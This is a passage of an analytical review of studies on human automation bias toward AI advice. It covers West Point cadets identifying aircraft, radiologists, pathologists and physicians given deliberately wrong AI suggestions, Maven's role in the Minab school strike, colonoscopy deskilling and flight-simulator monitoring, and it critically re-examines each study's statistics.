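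The cadets knew more about AI, with about 14% answering both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of the full 2022 sample. They were also more sceptical of its accuracy. Among the public, the share who thought AI was more accurate than humans was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed. Among the cadets, the share who disagreed was larger by 7 points.

To measure errors, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against the picture.

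| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting a correct AI answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets made commission errors less than half as often as the public, in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice compared with 9.0%. These rates are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. The adjusted figures are about twice as high because they come from a regression on the 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong. They are more useful because they estimate how likely a person is to follow the AI when it errs. Their 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

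The counts do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce their algorithm aversion, although both groups seem to have rejected correct advice at equally high rates. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or about 258, then 229 "rejections" would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct answers. But correct advice contradicts only a person whose first answer is wrong, and at the cadets' practice accuracy that would have happened in only about 60 rounds. Most of the 229 must be cadets who were right to begin with, saw that the AI agreed and kept their answer.

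Subtracting the "rejections" from the rounds with correct advice gives a rough estimate of how often people adopted the AI's correct answer. Cadets did so in about 29 of the 60 disagreements, or about half, and the public in about 78 of 380, or a fifth. These estimates assume that people did as well in the timed rounds as in practice, and they would change a lot if the split between right and wrong advice were slightly different. They still suggest that the cadets may have been better than the public at accepting good advice as well as at refusing bad advice.

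Cadets also responded to how the adviser was described. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was "extensively tested" and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while comparable members of the public switched in about 11.5% either way. Kahn and colleagues also list higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, without explaining the difference. They see the cadets' response to the description as a sign of justified confidence. The response was sensible given the information the cadets had, but the description was unrelated to how often the adviser was right, so following it could not improve their accuracy.

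### What protected the cadets

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and how to work with it. Kahn and colleagues think this training probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. Their regression gives little support to the idea that knowledge of AI explains the cadets' performance. Being a cadet was the only significant predictor of errors in the model, which also included AI background, attitudes to AI, practice accuracy, age and sex. More AI background was associated with slightly more errors, but the estimate was smaller than its margin of uncertainty.

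AI knowledge may still matter, because the regression treats the effect of AI background as a straight line, and a rise followed by a fall, like the one in the 2022 survey, could show up as no effect. But the survey's curve does not explain the cadets' results. Their average index was 0.41, almost exactly where the fitted equation predicts the most switching, yet they switched much less than the public. The comparison is loose because Kahn and colleagues gave the three measures equal weight and added science and engineering degrees to the index. The unadjusted averages peak near 0.2, which would put the cadets past the point of most switching.

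The cadets' skill at the task is at least as good an explanation. A person who can see that the wing tips are the wrong shape has a reason to reject the AI's answer, whatever she knows about machine learning. The comparable sample of the public scored 52% in practice, so most of them had little basis for rejecting the advice they were given.

Practice accuracy was not a significant predictor in the regression, which seems to count against this explanation. But five practice rounds are a crude test of skill, and skill affects this measure of error in two opposite ways. It makes people less likely to give way to wrong advice, but it also gives them more chances to do so, because wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer is right. At their practice accuracy, the cadets would have had about 200 right answers contradicted by wrong advice and given way in 20 cases, or 10%. The public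 would have had about 415 contradicted and given way in 143, or about a third. This gap is wider than the published percentages suggest, and an analysis that does not separate opportunities to err from the tendency to err could easily miss the effect of skill.

Other differences could matter. The cadets were all at one selective American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier, before many people had used a chatbot. The cadets may also have tried harder, because identifying aircraft is closer to their future work. Testing the training itself would require giving it to only some cadets.

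Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* overstates the evidence, since nobody compared cadets before and after training. In the same article, Horowitz, a co-author of both studies and a former Pentagon official, says that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The result also weakens the 2022 survey's reason for using the general public, which was that military personnel would do this task no differently.

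Both experiments leave out much of what an operator does. They could not measure omission errors, because participants never had a chance to act without advice. Participants also judged pictures, whereas the crew of the USS Vincennes never saw the airliner and had to combine radar readings, radio signals and reports from colleagues.

### People who say they know the task

Asking people how expert they are is a poor substitute for testing them. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) studied 529 people recruited online to play a game about restaurant bills. Three diners share the bill equally, and each chooses between a cheap hot dog and an expensive lobster. Lobster is always the better choice in a single meal, but over many meals a diner may do better by ordering hot dogs and encouraging the others to do the same. Each participant played against two simulated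 diners and could consult an AI adviser, the "Dining Guru", which estimated how the others would respond.

Before the game, participants rated their familiarity with games of this kind. After some training, they took an eleven-question test of how well they understood it. Those who claimed more familiarity did worse on the test. They also reported more trust in the adviser afterwards but followed its advice less. A person one standard deviation higher in claimed familiarity was about 0.24 standard deviations higher in stated trust and 0.29 lower in use of the advice.

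Ignoring the adviser was usually a mistake. Participants made the best choice 59% of the time, while the adviser was right 78% of the time in its accurate version, 68% with moderate errors and 60% with severe ones. People who thought they knew the task were therefore prone to algorithm aversion in this game, even though they said they trusted the algorithm. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that these participants thought the advice was good but expected to do better themselves, or that they were being polite to the researchers. A habit of agreeing with survey statements would also produce high scores for both familiarity and trust.

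Explaining the advice with a bar chart of expected points helped only people who said they hardly knew such games. Their use of the advice rose from about 30% to 40%. Among those who reported the most familiarity, explanations did not increase use and were associated with a poorer understanding of what was happening in the game.

Participants were better at spotting a faulty adviser when they had to supply its inputs. In one version, they used sliders to estimate the other diners' behaviour before the adviser would answer, and they followed it less if it was error-prone. When the adviser did everything automatically, its errors did not make them follow it less. Supplying the inputs gave participants some familiarity with the system, because they could compare their inputs with its output.

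The study concerned familiarity with a task, whereas Horowitz and Kahn measured familiarity with AI, but both relied on self-reports. In the aircraft survey, switching rose most steeply with the familiarity measure. An organisation that assigns people to supervise AI based on how they rate their own knowledge may choose some of the wrong people.

### Maven and the war with Iran

Armed forces already use decision support systems far more complex than an adviser that labels aircraft "friend" or "enemy". Ukraine uses several to combine battlefield data, and Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to suggest targets in Gaza. The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), it combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals,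 classifies targets and recommends weapons. It also contains Anthropic's language model Claude, which ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes.

AI targeting systems are attractive because they are fast. Kahn and colleagues cite an exercise in which about 20 people in an American corps used Maven to match the targeting work of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. However, officers had selected many of the targets long before, and different teams could review them in parallel.

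Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that Maven identifies objects with roughly 60% accuracy. That average does not show how accurately Maven would identify a building whose use has changed.

More than 20,000 people in the US military were using the Maven Smart System by mid-2025, according to Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*, but journalists have written much more about the software than about how its users were trained. We can't infer what they learned from West Point's courses. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that armed forces are well placed to prevent over-reliance because they control testing, procedures and training more tightly than most employers. Her example is Navy pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies it more safely. Such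 control can also spread bad habits, as it did when the Army taught Patriot crews to trust their system.

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to at least 168, most of them children. The building had once been inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but it was walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016.

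The best-supported finding is that the target record was out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report about the investigation, says that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so, as with the Patriot's clock, the information did not reach the people who needed it. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

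AI's role is less certain. In March, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported former officials' view that people had failed to notice the changes or enter them in the database. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* relayed a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators had also found over-reliance on AI. Both accounts could be true, since Maven could have passed on an old human error to reviewers who then trusted it too much. But the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, and the claim of over-reliance rests on unnamed people's descriptions of it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain'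 led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing published shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school.

Wider claims about Maven are even harder to connect to particular mistakes by operators. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after AI was introduced there, but the increase alone cannot show whether the software, its users or a change in the fighting was responsible.

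General knowledge of AI would have done little to help someone reviewing the Minab target. The reviewer needed system familiarity, which here meant knowing how old the images were and that some intelligence never reached the database. The harder rounds of the aircraft experiments, in which a decisive feature was hidden, come closest to the reviewer's position, but Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their error analysis because participants could not check the advice.

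According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. This check might have caught the mistake, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for the comparison at Minab. A reviewer who saw only the current image and a database entry reading "military" would have had little reason to ask for it.

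## Doctors given wrong advice by AI

The West Point experiment suggested that skill at a task protects people from wrong advice, but it measured skill with only five practice rounds. Studying doctors allows a better test, because specialists have years more practice than trainees and researchers can show both the same cases. Since 2023, several research teams have done this, giving the doctors some advice they knew was wrong.

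### Twenty-seven radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, with the help of a supposed AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean greater suspicion of cancer. The category helps to decide whether a woman returns to routine screening, has another scan soon or has a biopsy. The system suggested the correct category for each of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but suggested a wrong one for 12 of the other 40.

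| Group | Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists still rated five or six of the 12 mammograms correctly on average, while inexperienced ones got only two or three right. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports these figures, and also that the inexperienced group gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2.

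The researchers, not an AI, chose the suggested categories, so the errors may not resemble those of real software. They also acknowledge that they did not compare these results with reading without AI, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% measures only the difference between good and bad advice. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would have rated half of the mammograms correctly, good advice helped them about as much as bad advice hurt them, but if they would have rated only 25% correctly, the bad advice did little harm.

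All three groups gave a different answer from the system's correct suggestion about a fifth of the time, so they were not following it blindly. If the figures for correct suggestions hold for the 28 such cases among the last 40, the inexperienced group was correct in about 62% of the 40 and the very experienced group in about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%, so the inexperienced radiologists would have done better on average by trusting the system more, even though it misled them badly on the other 12 cases. They also had a low opinion of their own skill, which gave them a sensible reason to defer to it.

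However, none of them had good grounds for a 9 out of 10. By the exact version of the rule of three, ten correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. The error rate in the next 40 cases was 30%. The researchers had also arranged for the first ten answers to be correct, so this track record came from a different process than the cases that followed.

An error rate of 30% is much higher than a hospital would accept, which limits what the experiment shows about ordinary practice. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion every three or four cases have many chances to become suspicious. If only one suggestion in a hundred were wrong, they would have far fewer chances, and might be more likely to follow the wrong one. But doctors who use a real system for months could learn where it tends to fail, which the radiologists in this experiment had no time to do.

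### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The mistakes of real software also mislead experienced readers. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial product made by Lunit. The software marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100, and the readers saw every mark with a score of at least 10. The researchers deliberately included many mammograms that the software had got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

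On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (about ten cancers) to 39% with it (five or six). The readers' misses were omission errors. Each reader had already examined the same images without AI, which provided a baseline that the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues lacked.

With false marks, however, the readers raised fewer false alarms than they did unaided. Their specificity on the 14 mammograms without cancer that the software had marked rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it unaided, but only two did with AI. A reader could reasonably take such low scores to mean there was little to worry about, in which case the AI's advice was partly right.

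Another possible explanation for both results is that the readers became less willing to recall women for further tests in the second round, which would lead them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The software may have caused this, but so may the repetition, because every reader worked without AI first. Having half of the readers start with AI would have separated the two possible causes.

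The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, the readers' gaze settled on 0.44 places per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that this explains the drop in detection, because a reassuring screen made the readers search less. This is plausible, but the rate fell by only 6% while detection fell by almost half. Such a small change can account for the missed cancers only if the readers skipped the places that mattered most.

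The readers had long experience with mammograms, but Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that they had little experience reading them with AI. They might have searched unmarked areas more carefully if they had known which cancers this product tends to miss.

These results do not mean that the software makes screening worse. Suppose it catches a share s of all cancers. If readers' sensitivity rises by g percentage points on the cancers it catches and falls by 32 points on those it misses, then

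change in sensitivity = s × g − (1 − s) × 32 points

In the test set, the software caught 26 of the 40 cancers, or 65%. At that rate, it would have to add about 17 points on the cancers it caught to make up for the losses on those it missed. If it caught 90%, 4 points would be enough.

Evidence from actual screening suggests that the gains from AI can be larger than the losses. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two people. Among 105,934 participants, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76. Readers using AI may still have overlooked some cancers because the software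 had not marked them.

### Pathologists who moved halfway towards the AI

Wrong advice can also sway doctors who don't fully adopt it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Each specialist judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with a prediction from an AI system. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown.

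This AI was real, and its errors came from distribution shift. The researchers trained it on one collection of breast cancer images, then applied it to images from that collection and two others, including one of bowel cancer. It was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest.

A statistical model of the answers found that the specialists gave the AI's prediction almost as much weight as their own first estimate:

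final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × AI's prediction

Suppose that a pathologist correctly estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and the AI predicts 40%. If we leave out the constant, her new estimate is 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 28.6%. Her estimate has moved less than halfway to the AI's, but it is now above the 25% that a sample needs for a common type of DNA sequencing. If the laboratory then tests the sample, which has too few tumour cells, it may miss a mutation that matters for treatment.

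Rosbach and colleagues found that the specialists crossed this line in the AI's direction in 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The researchers report the 38 cases as a 7% rate of automation bias. Like the 3.9% error rate for the West Point cadets, this rate is a share of all cases, including those in which the AI was right, so it understates how often wrong advice misled people. It may also include some changes that the AI did not cause. Estimates of tumour cells vary a great deal, and a specialist who repeats one after two weeks may cross the line by chance. A group that made both estimates without AI would have shown how often this happens.

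The AI nevertheless made the estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the mean distance from the truth fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and with the countdown it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. The average error fell even though harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones by 38 to 29, because most estimates moved closer to the truth without crossing the 25% line. A laboratory that judged the system by its average error would overlook the harmful changes.

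The specialists could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since poor predictions influenced them less than good ones, but they still did not ignore the poor ones. There were 19 harmful reversals both with and without time pressure, but the mean error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 points when the specialists were hurried.

More experienced specialists relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's prediction) to 1 (adopting it), reliance averaged 0.51. It fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15. This measure includes good advice as well as bad, so the experienced specialists' lower reliance may partly come from rejecting good advice. Only two of the 28 specialists had under 5 years' experience, so the comparison at that end is weak.

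### When experience protects doctors

Three other studies from 2026 compared less and more experienced doctors who received wrong advice. The less experienced doctors did worse in all three, but the studies differ greatly in how well experience protected doctors against the wrong advice.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment that Pesapane led with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of an AI system's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice first, they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%). The two least experienced radiologists followed it in 25 of 60 cases (42%) and the two most experienced in 18 of 60 (30%), a gap that one unusually trusting person could produce.

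In another 180 cases, the radiologists recorded their own answer before seeing the altered advice. They still switched from a correct answer to the wrong one in 61 cases, or 34%. Pesapane recommends forming a reading before opening the AI's output and calls this the cheapest protection available, but his results give it little support. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because a radiologist who saw the advice first might have reached the same wrong answer without it, whereas one who had already recorded the right answer must have changed her mind.

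Adding heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of the image influenced the AI, roughly halved both rates, to 18% and 17%. A radiologist who sees that the AI was responding to an unimportant area has a reason to doubt its advice. But the radiologists saw the heatmaps in the last of three phases, after reading the same mammograms twice, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Heatmaps also don't guarantee that radiologists will reject wrong advice. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the system that Dratsch and colleagues simulated displayed a heatmap too.

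In a study of 20 trainee radiologists in Turkey, experience gave almost complete protection against wrong AI advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) used 15 invented cases, each with a written report describing the breast images and an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. The researchers prepared a right and a wrong version of every estimate, and each trainee saw only one version, chosen at random. Differences in difficulty between cases therefore cannot explain the results, although this study too had no group without AI.

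Ten of the trainees were in their first three years. They recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging, and their rates were 90.7% and 89.3%. The difference was largest for cancers that the AI rated as less risky than they were. The junior trainees' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, while the senior trainees' accuracy rose slightly, from 88% to 96%.

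Trainees who recognised the problem did not always make the right decision. When they put a case in the correct BI-RADS group despite a wrong estimate, they still followed the AI's advice on the next step in 19.4% of cases. The reverse, a wrong group with the right next step, occurred in only 4.3%. The researchers think the trainees may have used the AI's estimate for reassurance about what to do. A cautious trainee might also order a biopsy because ignoring a high estimate would be hard to justify later if the woman turned out to have cancer.

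The fourth-year trainees resisted wrong advice better than specialists with ten years' experience, more likely because their task was easier than because they were better at spotting errors. The trainees worked from written findings, so someone else had already done the difficult part of reading the mammogram. The wrong estimates also differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, which made them easy to notice for anyone who understood the report. An answer counted as correct if it fell within the right one of three broad groups. The specialists had to interpret the images themselves and choose the exact category, and the wrong suggestion was often defensible.

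The weakest evidence comes from autism diagnosis. In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 American clinicians and medical students real case notes and asked whether each child needed an autism evaluation. For two of each participant's four cases, a program underlined relevant behaviour in the notes and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, participants still in training were right in none of four decisions, and those who had finished training were right in four of six. If training made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the fully trained group would still occur about 7% of the time.

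The program's suggestion was wrong for only two of the children. The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the notes for one of them stating that the child had autism, while the program suggested the child did not. Two of six participants got this case right with the program's help, and three of six did without it. Since half of those working without the program also contradicted the notes, carelessness or disagreement with the record may explain some of the errors that the researchers attribute to the AI.

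Leroy and colleagues also suggest that trained clinicians may be too sceptical of the program, but their evidence is a small difference. When the program was right, trained clinicians were right 9 times out of 16 and trainees 11 times out of 16. Overall, participants were right in 57% of decisions with the program and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They felt somewhat more confident with the program.

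The studies suggest that subject expertise helps doctors resist wrong advice, especially when the advice conflicts with something they can see. A senior trainee who reads a description of an obvious cancer next to a low risk estimate can see the conflict at once. A difference of one category on an ambiguous image is harder to spot. When software has left a cancer unmarked, there may be no conflict to notice, and the reader has to search the whole image as if the software were not there. That may be why the experienced readers in the Nottingham study by Taib and colleagues missed so many cancers. None of the studies assigned experience at random, and people who stay in a specialty for ten years may have been more careful from the start.

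### Twenty hours of AI training

Leroy and colleagues recommend that hospitals teach clinicians about AI before they introduce such programs, but a trial in Pakistan shows that this may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led in the summer of 2025. The trial tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

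The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual reference works and choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. A randomly chosen half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and of a kind that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

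| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The score for the top diagnosis includes partial credit, so it differs from the percentage of correct answers. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, the best diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9 and a wrong one none. A physician who moved from the best diagnosis to a reasonable alternative lost half of the points for that case.

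These averages cover all six cases, although the advice was wrong in only three. If the planted errors did not affect the other three, reasoning scores on the flawed cases were about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician reports that roughly 70% of participants consulted the model. If the errors did not affect those who never consulted it, scores on the flawed cases were about 40 points lower among those who did. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the 14-point average understates the effect of reading a wrong recommendation.

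Both groups had AI advice, so the gap of 14 points does not measure how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. It combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice:

gap = (score with good advice − score alone) + (score alone − score with flawed advice)

The trial cannot show what physicians would have scored without advice. If they would have scored 85%, good advice added nothing and the planted errors account for the whole gap. If they would have scored 73%, the flawed recommendations left them no worse off than having none, and the other group scored higher because its advice was better. The unaided score could also lie between these values or outside them.

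Other evidence gives only a hint of how much of the gap is harm. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians therefore made little use of the good advice available to them. If the physicians in Pakistan also gained little from good advice, nearly all of the gap would be harm. But they had taken a course on using the model, which may have increased both their gains from its good answers and their losses from its bad ones.

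The trial also had no untrained group, so it does not show that AI training is useless. Physicians without the course might have scored even lower with the flawed advice. Testing the training would take four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either good or flawed advice. The trial does show that flawed advice can still mislead AI-trained physicians when they choose freely whether to use the model.

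The course might have left the physicians vulnerable because knowing that language models make plausible errors does not tell a physician which three recommendations are wrong. To find them, she has to work through all six cases using her own medical knowledge, with an average of twelve and a half minutes for each. Knowing about AI could help her most if it led her to spend that time checking. In a later trial, a team including Sheikh and Alizai tested a nudge meant to make physicians check advice more closely when it was less accurate.

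### Detection rates after routine use of AI

If subject expertise is the best defence, it matters whether doctors lose it by working with AI, as Bainbridge expected plant operators to lose theirs under automation. Colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, has provided an early test. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

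Software that marks possible adenomas on the live video raises this rate. Sánchez cites two randomised trials. The rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in one with 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other, with 1,058 patients. Much of the gain in the 685-patient trial came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. Neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed or died from bowel cancer.

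Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had become used to such software and then examined patients without it. According to Sánchez, the share of unassisted examinations that detected an adenoma fell from 28.4% before routine use of AI to 22.4% afterwards. That is 60 fewer per 1,000 examinations, a relative drop of 21%.

The doctors' skill may have declined, but the study was observational, so other explanations are possible. The patients in the later period were different people and may have had fewer adenomas. Once a clinic has AI, the examinations it still does without it may also be unusual, for example because the cases are simpler or the clinic is busy that day. Without random assignment, such differences can lower the detection rate even if the doctors are as good as before. Sánchez treats the result as a signal from a single study that can suggest a hypothesis,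 and concludes that the size and duration of any such effect remain unknown.

Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost skill in Bainbridge's sense. Doctors used to seeing marks on the screen might search less actively on a day without them, and recover after a few weeks. The readers in the study by Taib and colleagues behaved similarly during a single session with AI, which is too short for anyone to forget how to read a mammogram. A lasting loss of skill would be more serious, because a doctor could not reverse it just by paying attention. To distinguish the two, researchers could randomly assign some clinics to use the software for a year, then have all the clinics work without it and track the detection rate over the next few months.

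A replication would also help, but Sánchez appraised only this one study of skill retention in detail. He searched four databases in July and August 2026, but he chose his sources by judgement and did not try to find every study, so he may have left out others.

How much the fall matters in practice depends on how often doctors have to work without the software. Suppose they lose 6 percentage points in unassisted examinations and keep the gain of 9 to 14 points that the randomised trials found in assisted ones. A clinic would then find adenomas in more patients overall than before it adopted AI if it used the software in more than about 30 to 40% of examinations. This calculation mixes results from different countries and assumes that doctors' own detection matters little once the software is on. If the software misses an adenoma and the doctor has stopped looking for herself, the loss extends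 to assisted examinations too.

A clinic could easily miss this. While the software works, the clinic's detection rate with AI may look better than ever, but that rate doesn't measure how well the doctors would do on their own. The clinic would find out when the system failed or a patient had a kind of growth the software couldn't recognise. To find out earlier, the clinic would have to keep doing some randomly chosen examinations without AI and count what the doctors find.

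Bainbridge's concern about later generations applies to trainees, who may never learn to find adenomas without marks on the screen. A study like the Polish one could not detect this, because a trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier detection rate to compare with. Writing about mammography in an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, asks for particular care in preparing young radiologists and for research on how automation bias affects learning.

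## Experiments on noticing that an AI system has become unreliable

A doctor who keeps all her skill can still be misled if she doesn't notice that the software she uses has become less accurate. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, for example, the wrong suggestions came only after ten correct ones. Other researchers have studied more directly whether people notice such errors. They let people work with a system for a while, then change how reliable it is, give it unfamiliar cases, or show people evidence that contradicts it.

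### Watching gauges in a flight simulator

In the classic experiment, which comes from research on cockpits, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people operate a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes in more detail what appears to be part of the same research, with 24 people.

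These participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one gauge drifted from its normal position. If the software caught the fault, it showed a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. If it missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers told everyone that the software was not completely reliable.

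For half of the participants, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute period for some of them and 9 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Both halves therefore had the same average number of missed faults to find, 4.5 per period.

People whose software varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the detection rate of those whose software had constant reliability stayed low. The difference was statistically significant in every period except the first ten minutes. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off without changing anything else. The people who had worked with software of constant reliability then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the others.

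The participants whose software caught only 9 of 16 faults were no more alert than those whose software caught 14. In the 100 minutes before the shutdown, the less reliable software had missed 70 faults for each participant who used it, so they had plenty of evidence that it was poor. With only 24 people in four groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two reliability levels. It still suggests that people can become complacent about a bad system if it fails at a steady rate.

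Parasuraman and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. The simulator's design may also have contributed. When a participant overlooked a fault, the simulator corrected it after ten seconds without notifying her. A person who rarely looked at the gauges therefore saw few failures, which gave her little reason to look more often.

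The people with variable software stayed vigilant without doing measurably worse at steering or managing fuel. But engineers have no reason to make a good system erratic to keep its operators alert. Variable software and a person who catches 80% of what it misses together fix about 15 of every 16 faults, and software that caught that many would do as well with nobody watching.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught the software's failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, whether or not the software's reliability varied. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise concludes that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. If so, a fairly simple remedy would be for employers to give operators less to do.

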